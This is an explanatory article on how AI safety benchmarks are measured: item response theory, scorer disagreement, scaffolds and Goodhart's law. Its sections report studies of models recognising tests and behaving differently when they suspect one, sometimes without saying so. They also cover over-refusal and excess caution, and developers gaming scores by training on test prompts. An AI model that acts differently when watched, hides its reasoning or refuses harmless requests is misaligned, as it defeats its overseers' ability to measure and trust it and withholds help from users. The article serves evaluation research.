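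Suppose a refusal test contains two requests for the same phishing email, one blunt and one presenting the email as training material for bank staff. Model C has an ability of 0 and Model D has an ability of 2.

| Item | a | b | Chance that Model C refuses | Chance that Model D refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 1 | −2 | 88% | 98% |
| Disguised request | 2 | 1 | 12% | 88% |

Both models will probably refuse the blunt request, so it does little to separate them, while the disguised request separates them well. Statisticians measure this with an item's information, a²P(1 − P). For a model with an ability of 1, the disguised request has an information of 1.00 and the blunt one 0.045, so about 22 blunt requests provide as much information as one disguised request.

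An adaptive test uses this fact to save time. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the response, and then picks the remaining item that is most informative at that estimate. Different models get different items, but the formula puts their results on the same scale.

The models' abilities and the items' difficulties are unknown beforehand, so a computer estimates both by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It needs results from many models to do this well. The fitted values can then expose faulty items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a faulty safety item in RM-Bench, a test of models that compare two responses. The item's answer key marks a reply giving an invented slang meaning of "brown rice" as better than one that called the question nonsensical.

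Desai and colleagues used the one-parameter version to check their rankings. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They measured how often the predictions gave a higher probability to a pass than to a failure. Separate abilities raised this rate by 0.012 for two tests of the same capability concept and by 0.032 for two tests of the same safety concept. The gain was largest, at 0.062, for a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test. However, a higher shared ability in this model can only raise the chance of passing on both tests, so it can't represent one trait that helps on the first and hurts on the second. The larger gain therefore doesn't show that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits.

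### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

A statistical model with two parameters for each item and several underlying traits can represent such a trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute collected responses from up to 192 AI models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They estimated each AI model's ability on each benchmark separately, then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between scores.

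One factor explained 47% of the variation in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team chose three factors and named them after the benchmarks involved.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Relation to refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Correlation of 0.01 |
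| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Correlation of 0.65 |

Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. A single tendency to refuse requests could produce all of these scores, so the strictness factor makes sense.

The other two names are more doubtful. Do-Not-Answer is a refusal benchmark, and it isn't obvious why it should be grouped with TruthfulQA. The "contextual harm" factor contains only AdvBench, which consists of plainly harmful requests, and a health benchmark. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching the response for set phrases, so the factor could partly reflect a shared scoring method, as with the courtesy and honesty ratings that Campbell and Fiske examined. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names only summarise the pattern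 and are not validated constructs. Their statistical criteria disagreed about whether two or three factors were needed, and they regard only the presence of at least two as firmly established.

Either way, a plain average of the eight scores is hard to interpret. It counts strictness several times, because several benchmarks measure it, and then partly cancels it with OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging made the total much easier to predict from a few items: with 25 chosen at random, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82. But the reversed score gives a model credit for refusing harmless questions. Most people want a chatbot that turns away a fraudster and also helps a chemistry student, so the original average is closer to what they value, even though it is less coherent. Statistics can show that refusing harmful requests and answering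 harmless ones conflict in current models, but how much of one to give up for the other is a value judgement, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Ten items instead of hundreds

The same study found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The researchers fitted the item parameters on three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. Ten adaptive items reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 and gave estimates with 18–34% less error than ten random items. This cuts the work of running these benchmarks by 97–99%, so a developer could test every intermediate version of a model, not only the final one.

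Selecting items with item response theory has the largest advantage over random choice in very short tests. But with 50 items, random selection estimated the scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. A developer who can run 50 or 100 items may not need item response theory, and random selection doesn't depend on parameters that could go out of date.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report similar savings on six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, up to 99.9% on the 5,694 items of AIR-Bench 2024. They also argue that the method separates models whose scores cluster near the top. On a set of hostile prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This spread is partly due to the change of scale. On 1,000 prompts, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and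 one failure. That difference is already large, and the ability scale makes it easier to see, but whether the 43 failures matter depends on what the model did in them.

### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results on the HELM Safety leaderboard. Four of its datasets seemed like they might measure this tendency. In three of them, almost every model passed almost every item (mean pass rates were 0.92 to 0.94), which left too little variation to analyse. They could therefore test only HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 0.67. They used 81 models and 398 items, and counted a response as safe only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score.

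HarmBench contains 199 direct harmful requests, 99 "contextual" ones that come with a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared how well they predicted the hidden part. They did this five times. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result. The last column below converts log-loss back into a typical value of p.

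| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter form | 0.470 | 63% |
| Best model with one dimension | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions: HarmBench's harm topics | 0.255 | 77% |

The best one-dimensional model gives each item a minimum chance of passing. A three-dimensional model predicted better in all five trials. Grouping items by the seven topics didn't predict usefully better than grouping them by the three types, and it needed more parameters. The data therefore show that one trait is too few for these models and this scorer, but not how many traits there are.

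Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but ability on copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because reproducing a song lyric depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that has never seen the lyric passes even if it doesn't refuse the request.

When the researchers removed the copyright items, two dimensions still did better than one in every trial, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Someone who wants a single refusal score from HarmBench could therefore get a fairly good one by leaving out those items. The researchers say the remaining difference doesn't establish two separate traits.

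#### Comparing developers

The second test was for items on which models from different companies behaved differently despite having the same overall ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, and exam boards routinely check for it. If boys and girls with equal mathematics ability have different success rates on a problem about cricket, the problem probably also tests knowledge of cricket. An average difference between the groups doesn't count, because the method compares only people, or models, of similar ability.

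Stewart and colleagues divided 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and compared the two companies on each item within each band. To decide how large a difference to flag, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the companies did not differ. They flagged 13 items when they estimated ability from all of HarmBench, but only one flag remained when they estimated ability separately for direct, contextual and copyright requests.

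In an invented example, two models from different companies each pass 300 of the 398 items. The first passes 95 of the 100 copyright items and 205 others, and the second passes 50 copyright items and 250 others. If each model is typical of its company, a comparison of models with equal total scores will show a large difference between the companies on copyright. A comparison based on copyright scores would match the first model with others that also pass about 95 copyright items, and the difference would disappear.

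The flags may therefore have come from adding unlike items together. But their disappearance doesn't prove that the companies' models behave alike. In the example, the first company really was better at avoiding copyright violations, and matching models on their copyright scores hid that difference. Stewart and colleagues give the same warning about their own result. The method could also miss moderate differences, because each band had only about ten models on average.

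### Why a short test can reproduce a mixed total

A handful of HarmBench items can reproduce the total score, even though that total doesn't measure a single ability. Spagliardi and colleagues used all 400 HarmBench items and found that a single estimated ability ranked models in nearly the same order as the full score, with a correlation of at least 0.97. Stewart and colleagues found that a single ability poorly explained which items each model passed. These findings are compatible because predicting a total is much easier than predicting the answers that make it up.

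Suppose that scores on HarmBench's roughly 300 harmful requests and its 100 copyright requests vary equally from model to model, and that the two correlate at 0.5. Because there are three times as many harmful requests, a model's score on them alone correlates with the total at 0.97. A short test with no copyright items could then reproduce the leaderboard almost perfectly, but a publisher worried about copyright would learn very little from it.

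The AI Security Institute study found at least two factors in its eight benchmarks, yet 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking on the combined score (with OR-Bench-Hard reversed) with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study also found that short tests work better when the benchmarks in a total point in the same direction, so failure to reproduce a total can be a warning sign. Success is weaker evidence that the benchmarks belong together, because a more efficient estimate of an incoherent composite "remains an incoherent composite", as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write in their appendix.

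A short test is still useful to someone who already considers the total score worth knowing. For example, a developer can use ten items to notice that this week's version of a model refuses much less than last week's, then run the full benchmark to find out where the refusals dropped.

### Few models, and many of them related

Psychologists usually fit item response models to answers from thousands of people. AI researchers have many more items than AI models to test, which makes the estimates unstable. If an item happens to divide the AI models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit, and an adaptive test will tend to select it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their AI models into two halves and choosing the 25 most discriminating items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench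 and 38% on HarmBench. After the researchers added assumptions that discouraged extreme values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

Correlations computed from few models are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.40, Ren and colleagues' cutoff for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. TruthfulQA's 0.81 is compatible with about 0.6 to 0.9. The difference between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak tests is too large to be due to chance, but the order of benchmarks in the middle of the table is uncertain.

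The models are also far from independent. Eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen 1.5, which share a developer and a training method, so they add much less information than eight unrelated models would. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 36 of the 192 in the AI Security Institute study. If one company trains all its models to refuse in the same way, that similarity can look like a general trait in a factor analysis. Desai and colleagues allow for this by treating each model family as a single unit when they calculate margins of error, which gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

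All of these results also depend on which models were tested. HarmBench might look one-dimensional among weak models that fail nearly everything, and the three saturated HELM datasets might separate those models well. None of the studies includes the leading models released in the autumn of 2026. Adding them would help, but most would come from the same few companies. Experiments that change a test and rerun it on the same model avoid much of this problem, because they compare each model with itself.

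## What happens to scores when the test conditions are changed

A published safety score comes from one set of prompts, one scorer and one way of running the model. Researchers can change one of these, keep the others the same, and see how much the score changes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did this with the prompts and scorers of the five benchmarks they compared: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions.

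### The same responses under five scorers

The researchers paired every prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations, including the five original benchmarks. They then tested 13 open models. Four were ordinary chat models, three were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and six were popular adaptations, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences between scorers on the same prompts come from the scoring and not from chance variation in the answers.

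The responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts received very different verdicts:

| Scorer | Responses counted as unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The experiment can't show which scorer's rule is right. The maker of a children's chatbot might prefer the ForbiddenQuestions rule, which fails almost any answer, while a police force might worry only about the specific harmful details that JailbreakBench's scorer checks for. But because the ForbiddenQuestions scorer fails 97% of responses, it can hardly distinguish between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of analyses that depended on differences between them.

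Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared how much a model's unsafe rate varied when only the scorer changed and when only the prompts changed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. For scale, the four lower rates in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The scorer seems to matter more, but it made the larger difference for only 8 of the 13 models, and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05, one-sided). They call this comparison suggestive.

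JailbreakBench's scorer gave the steadiest rates across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, against 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold. Part of the reason may be that when a scorer labels few responses unsafe, its rates have little room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is also steady, because its rates are close to 100% for nearly every prompt set.

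The choice of prompts affects how much the scorer matters. Scorers disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its builders had selected with a classifier for toxic language. They disagreed much less about responses to StrongREJECT's prompts, which ask for specific, checkable facts. A designer who writes prompts like StrongREJECT's can make a benchmark less dependent on its scorer, but will leave out many of the ambiguous requests that make safety hard to judge.

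### Rankings hold at the ends and shift in the middle

A harsh scorer could lower every model's score without changing the models' order. To check for this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models from least safe (1) to safest (13) in each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Google's Gemma-2 always ranked between 11th and 13th. Two of the three abliterated models always ranked between 1st and 4th, so a buyer could tell from any one of these benchmarks that those two were among the least safe.

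The models in between moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, a model adapted for financial work, spanned nine rank positions, and two other adapted models, one medical and one financial, spanned six each. Some of this movement is unavoidable, since models with similar scores change places easily and a model at the top can only move down. But it's a practical problem for a bank choosing between two specialised models, because which one looks safer could depend on the benchmark.

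### Ten kinds of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to individual types of harm. For fraud, they ranked the models by their fraud results on one benchmark and again on another, then correlated the two rankings. This correlation averaged 0.842 over all pairs of benchmarks that cover fraud. They compared it with the correlation between fraud and each other category within the same benchmark, which averaged 0.813. A category passes if the first average is higher.

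| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
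| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

Only four of the ten categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The abliterated models probably also raise the correlations in both columns, because a model that has lost its tendency to refuse will do badly in most categories on most benchmarks.

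The evidence is better for the three failures at the bottom, with gaps of 0.33 to 0.40. A model's privacy rank depends heavily on who built the test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found many borderline cases among the prompts that divided the scorers most, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only answers with usable steps. The categories were also matched only by name, so two sets of "privacy" prompts may ask about different things.

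In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's analysis, benchmarks rank these models similarly for harms such as fraud and malware, and much less similarly for privacy, hate and political campaigning. In their conclusion, they write that construct validity "holds for concrete harm categories", which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. In their results, they call the analysis exploratory and say that it doesn't test whether construct validity holds.

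### How automated judges go wrong

Two scorers may disagree because they define harm differently, but a judge model can also misapply its own definition. Researchers can detect this by comparing its verdicts with careful human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) made this comparison on 6,442 human-verified samples from tests in which attackers try to get round a model's safeguards. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip.

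Even a fairly good judge can distort the results when successful attacks are rare. The reported rate is

reported rate = true rate × h + (1 − true rate) × f

where h is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose an attack really works 5% of the time, h is 90% and f is 10%. The judge reports 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, nearly three times the true rate. Now suppose a second attack also works 5% of the time but produces rambling replies that raise f to 20%. Its reported rate is 23.5%, so it looks much stronger although it isn't. Anyone who knows h and f can work backwards to the true rate, unless the two are equal. The judge is then no better than chance, and its reported rate is the same however often the attack works.

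Errors this large do occur. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which judges overstated attack success three- to fourfold, depending on the model under attack. In another study they cite, an apology at the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts on individual responses and found only moderate correlations, even between judges of the same style, so it reports results under more than one judge.

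An early version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of the software around a model, detected refusals by searching for set phrases. The study later switched to a judge model, as originally planned. The two methods agreed poorly (0.35 after correction for chance), and the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged 39% of a set of intermediate steps as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4%.

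### The software around the model

Most safety benchmarks send a prompt straight to a model and score its reply. Products often put more software, called a scaffold, between the user and the model. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in four arrangements:

- The model answers directly.
- The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator (ReAct).
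- A second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise.
- The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers (map-reduce).

Each model answered up to 2,617 questions in each arrangement. The questions came from the bias test BBQ, the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, a set of sycophancy questions, and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, which measure whether a model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, Gringras analysed 60,112 responses.

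The average safety rate was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% with tools, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Compared with direct answers, map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions in this mix. The differences for tools and the critic were within the two percentage points that Gringras had chosen beforehand as too small to matter. But the effects on some individual benchmarks were larger than these averages suggest.

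| Benchmark | Direct safety rate | Change with tools | Change with a critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

(Changes are in percentage points and compare the same questions.)

The critic seemed harmless on average because a loss on BBQ offset gains on other tests. With a critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, and rose slightly on questions where the correct answer is "unknown". In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of steps constant and strengthened the instructions to look for bias. All six models then did worse on BBQ, by 2 to 22 points, and more often said that the answer was unknown when the passage gave it. The benchmark records this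 excessive caution as a decline in safety.

Averages across models can also mislead. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce hardly changed how often models resisted the user's opinion on average, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 49% to 32% and Llama 4's rose from 11% to 30%. The average would be of little use to a company running either model in a map-reduce system.

#### Why splitting the question lowered the scores

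Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the parts that the model worked on separately, including them only when the model combined the results. Gringras therefore reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with the options attached to every part. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

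Missing options therefore plausibly caused much of the decline, but the rerun also changed the instructions, so it doesn't isolate their effect. Some answers did become more biased. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

The result also depends on the implementation. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's version of map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's score by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, included the original question with every part and lowered the score by only 4. Neither figure gives the effect of map-reduce in general, so a company needs the figure for the software it runs.

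### Multiple choice or free text

Gringras also gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

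Models looked safer but less knowledgeable when questions were open-ended instead of multiple choice. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy result in multiple choice (57%, against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best in open-ended form (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2). Models may be more likely to agree with the user when that answer is listed as an option than when they write their own, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

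An answer key was used to score the multiple-choice replies and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gap between the two formats. A second model checked 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but no human rescored them blind. The test was also small, with only 70 questions on sycophancy and 10 on facts about AI.

Even with perfect scoring, the comparison wouldn't show which format gives the true rate of sycophancy. Chatbot users mostly type ordinary sentences, so the open-ended version is probably the better guide for a chatbot. The multiple-choice version might be the better guide for a tool that picks one of four responses to a customer complaint.

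### Would other benchmarks give the same order?

If a different team had picked four other safety benchmarks, would the models with the best averages still come out on top? Psychologists developed generalizability theory for questions of this kind. It divides the variation in scores into real differences between the test-takers and differences that depend on the particular tests or conditions. The generalizability coefficient is

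G = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance due to lasting differences between models and E is the variance that the choice of tests and conditions adds to their averages. If G is 1, the models would keep their relative positions on any similar set of tests. If G is 0, the averages say nothing about how the models would compare on another set.

Suppose Model A beats Model B by ten points on a bias test and loses by ten points on a sycophancy test. Even if both results are perfectly repeatable, which model has the higher average depends on how many tests of each type the publisher includes.

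Gringras first reported a G of 0.000, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite as near zero. Gringras has since revised this estimate to 0.25 after removing faulty records, including some labelled Gemini 3 Pro that came from a different model. The new analysis covers only five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether the average is useless or good.

The G estimate of 0.25 implies that lasting differences between the models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds about 4.5 points of error. Gringras calculates that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to about 0.51, so a publisher would have to run many more tests for an average that is still only moderately dependable. Reporting each benchmark separately avoids the problem of combining them, though each result still depends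 on that benchmark's format and scorer.

### When a model recognises the test

A test can also change a model's behaviour just by looking like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". To detect it, they can ask the model whether a conversation came from a test or from real use, or search its written reasoning (its chain of thought) for remarks about being tested, usually with a second model. They can also look for signs in the model's internal activity, which may reveal awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

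The two leading American laboratories have reported the problem repeatedly since 2025. The rates below come from different tests and methods, so they don't show which laboratory's models are more suspicious.

| Model | Where researchers looked | How often they found signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, during training | Written reasoning in alignment tests | Rose from 2% to 20.6% |
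| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal activity in behavioural tests | About 29% of transcripts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in simulated coding work | 9.6% of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in Apollo Research's tests | 41.1% to 50.6%, depending on reasoning effort |

The o3 figures come from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026). The increase came before any safety training, during training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and contained no alignment tests. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives those for Astra.

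A model's written remarks about being tested may understate its awareness of it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Its later card for Claude Mythos 5, reposted as *claude fable 5*, likewise says that the model does not always put such awareness into words. In one of o3's tests, remarks about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late stage of training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning.

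#### What recognition does to a score

Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises half of the test tasks as tests, the measured rate will be 1%, but the rate in real use, where it rarely suspects a test, would be close to 2%. Suspicion can also make the measured rate too high. When the UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated security exercises, the model sometimes broke the rules and often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it broke them only because it thought nobody could be hurt, the result overstated the danger. The institute didn't know how much this affected the result and began follow-up experiments.

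Researchers can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing its thoughts about testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed results so far. One study found that such changes altered how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. A third adjusted models' internal activity and found effects that differed in size and direction between models. Anthropic saw only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. High rates of test recognition therefore don't by themselves prove that a score is badly wrong.

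Some of what looks like a model recognizing a test may also be a reaction to the test's format. A model may respond differently to lettered options without recognizing that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats format as a rival explanation and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. Gringras's format experiment could not distinguish recognition of a test from a reaction to its format.

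OpenAI tried to make its test harder to recognise by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated version and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57%.

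This is useful evidence that voiced suspicion didn't cause the improvement. But a model may have been suspicious without saying so, and the tasks where models voiced no suspicion may have differed from the rest. There were also few serious flags to compare, 34 for Astra and 73 for its predecessor.

Other evaluators have declined to draw conclusions. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, had three days to test Astra and judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were many variations on three extreme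 scenarios, and the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them in runs where it didn't mention it. Running more variations would therefore have made the result more precise but not more trustworthy.

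## What happens to a safety measure once it becomes a target

A developer can also influence a safety score by training the model on prompts like those in the test, or by releasing only the version that scored best. Schools, police forces and factories have done similar things with their own targets. Two observations made about such cases in the 1970s still shape most discussion of AI benchmarks.

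### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain wanted to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for controlling the money supply through interest rates instead of direct limits on lending. The Bank changed its policy in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

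*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that Goodhart's law concerns real relationships that depend on the institutions of the time, not chance correlations. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* mentions supporting evidence from a comparison of several developed economies in 1985. In each country, the measure of money that policymakers targeted behaved differently from those they did not target. The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, came later, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to Strathern in 1997.

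Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, private contractors in a Texarkana teaching experiment earned more if their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions on the final test. In another, police forces under pressure to solve more crimes offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to further burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed.

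According to Goodhart's law, a measure will lose its meaning once it becomes a target. According to Campbell's law, pursuing it can also do damage. Both could happen to a refusal benchmark. Once developers train for the test, a score of 90% might no longer mean what it did before, and models might also start refusing to tell patients how much of a medicine is safe to take. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence and not at the test.

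### Four ways for a target to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often confuse. They describe someone who can't observe their goal directly and makes choices using a metric instead, for example by accepting anything that scores above a threshold. They call this person the regulator, but it could also be a buyer, or a developer choosing between versions of its own model.

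| Variant | Why the metric and the goal come apart | Example with a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | A buyer picks the top model on a leaderboard, but the prompts happened to suit that model |
| Extremal | The relationship doesn't hold at extreme scores | Among ordinary models, more refusals mean less harm, but a model that refuses everything also turns away a suicidal teenager asking for help |
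| Causal | The regulator changes the metric in a way that bypasses the goal | A developer notices that safer models apologise more and trains its model to apologise, but the model still gives the recipe |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims reacts to the metric | A seller who wants a better grade trains its model on the published prompts |

The developer in the causal example means well but misunderstands what makes models safe. The seller in the adversarial example may understand this but care more about the grade. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

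*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The objection is fair because the relationship between money and the economy changed in Goodhart's case, while in the regressional case the relationship between score and safety stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable because every imperfect metric has some error, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it is probably the easiest of the four variants to deal with, since ordinary statistics can correct for it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply with little warning.

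### Choosing the best of ten models

A simple calculation shows how much harm the regressional effect does by itself. Let S be a model's true safety and E the error in its test result. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other. The published score is

M = S + E

S and E have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so each accounts for half of it on average. The expected value of S for a model with score M is therefore M/2. A model that scores 2 is probably safer than average, but only about half as far above average as its score is.

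Now suppose a buyer picks the highest scorer of ten models. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The scores have a larger standard deviation, √2, so the top score averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18, and half of that is 1.09.

| How the buyer chooses | Expected safety of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0 |
| By score | 1.09 |
| By true safety, if anyone could see it | 1.54 |

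The buyer gets about 71% of the possible benefit from a test in which half the variation is error. The top score greatly overstates the winner's safety, but choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random. Expected safety also rises with more candidates, reaching 1.77 when the buyer picks the highest-scoring of 100 models.

This reassuring result depends on the error following a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when extreme errors are common enough, pushing the metric further can become useless for the real goal or even harm it. Suppose a scoring bug adds 10 points to one of the ten models, chosen at random. That model will almost always win, and the expected safety of the buyer's choice drops to 0, the same as if the buyer had picked at random.

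#### When developers can raise the error themselves

A developer can also add the 10 points to E deliberately, by training its model on the test prompts or on responses that the judge model is known to favour, and the arithmetic is the same as with the bug. The formula M/2 no longer works, because it relies on errors averaging 0, and outsiders don't know how much each developer has added.

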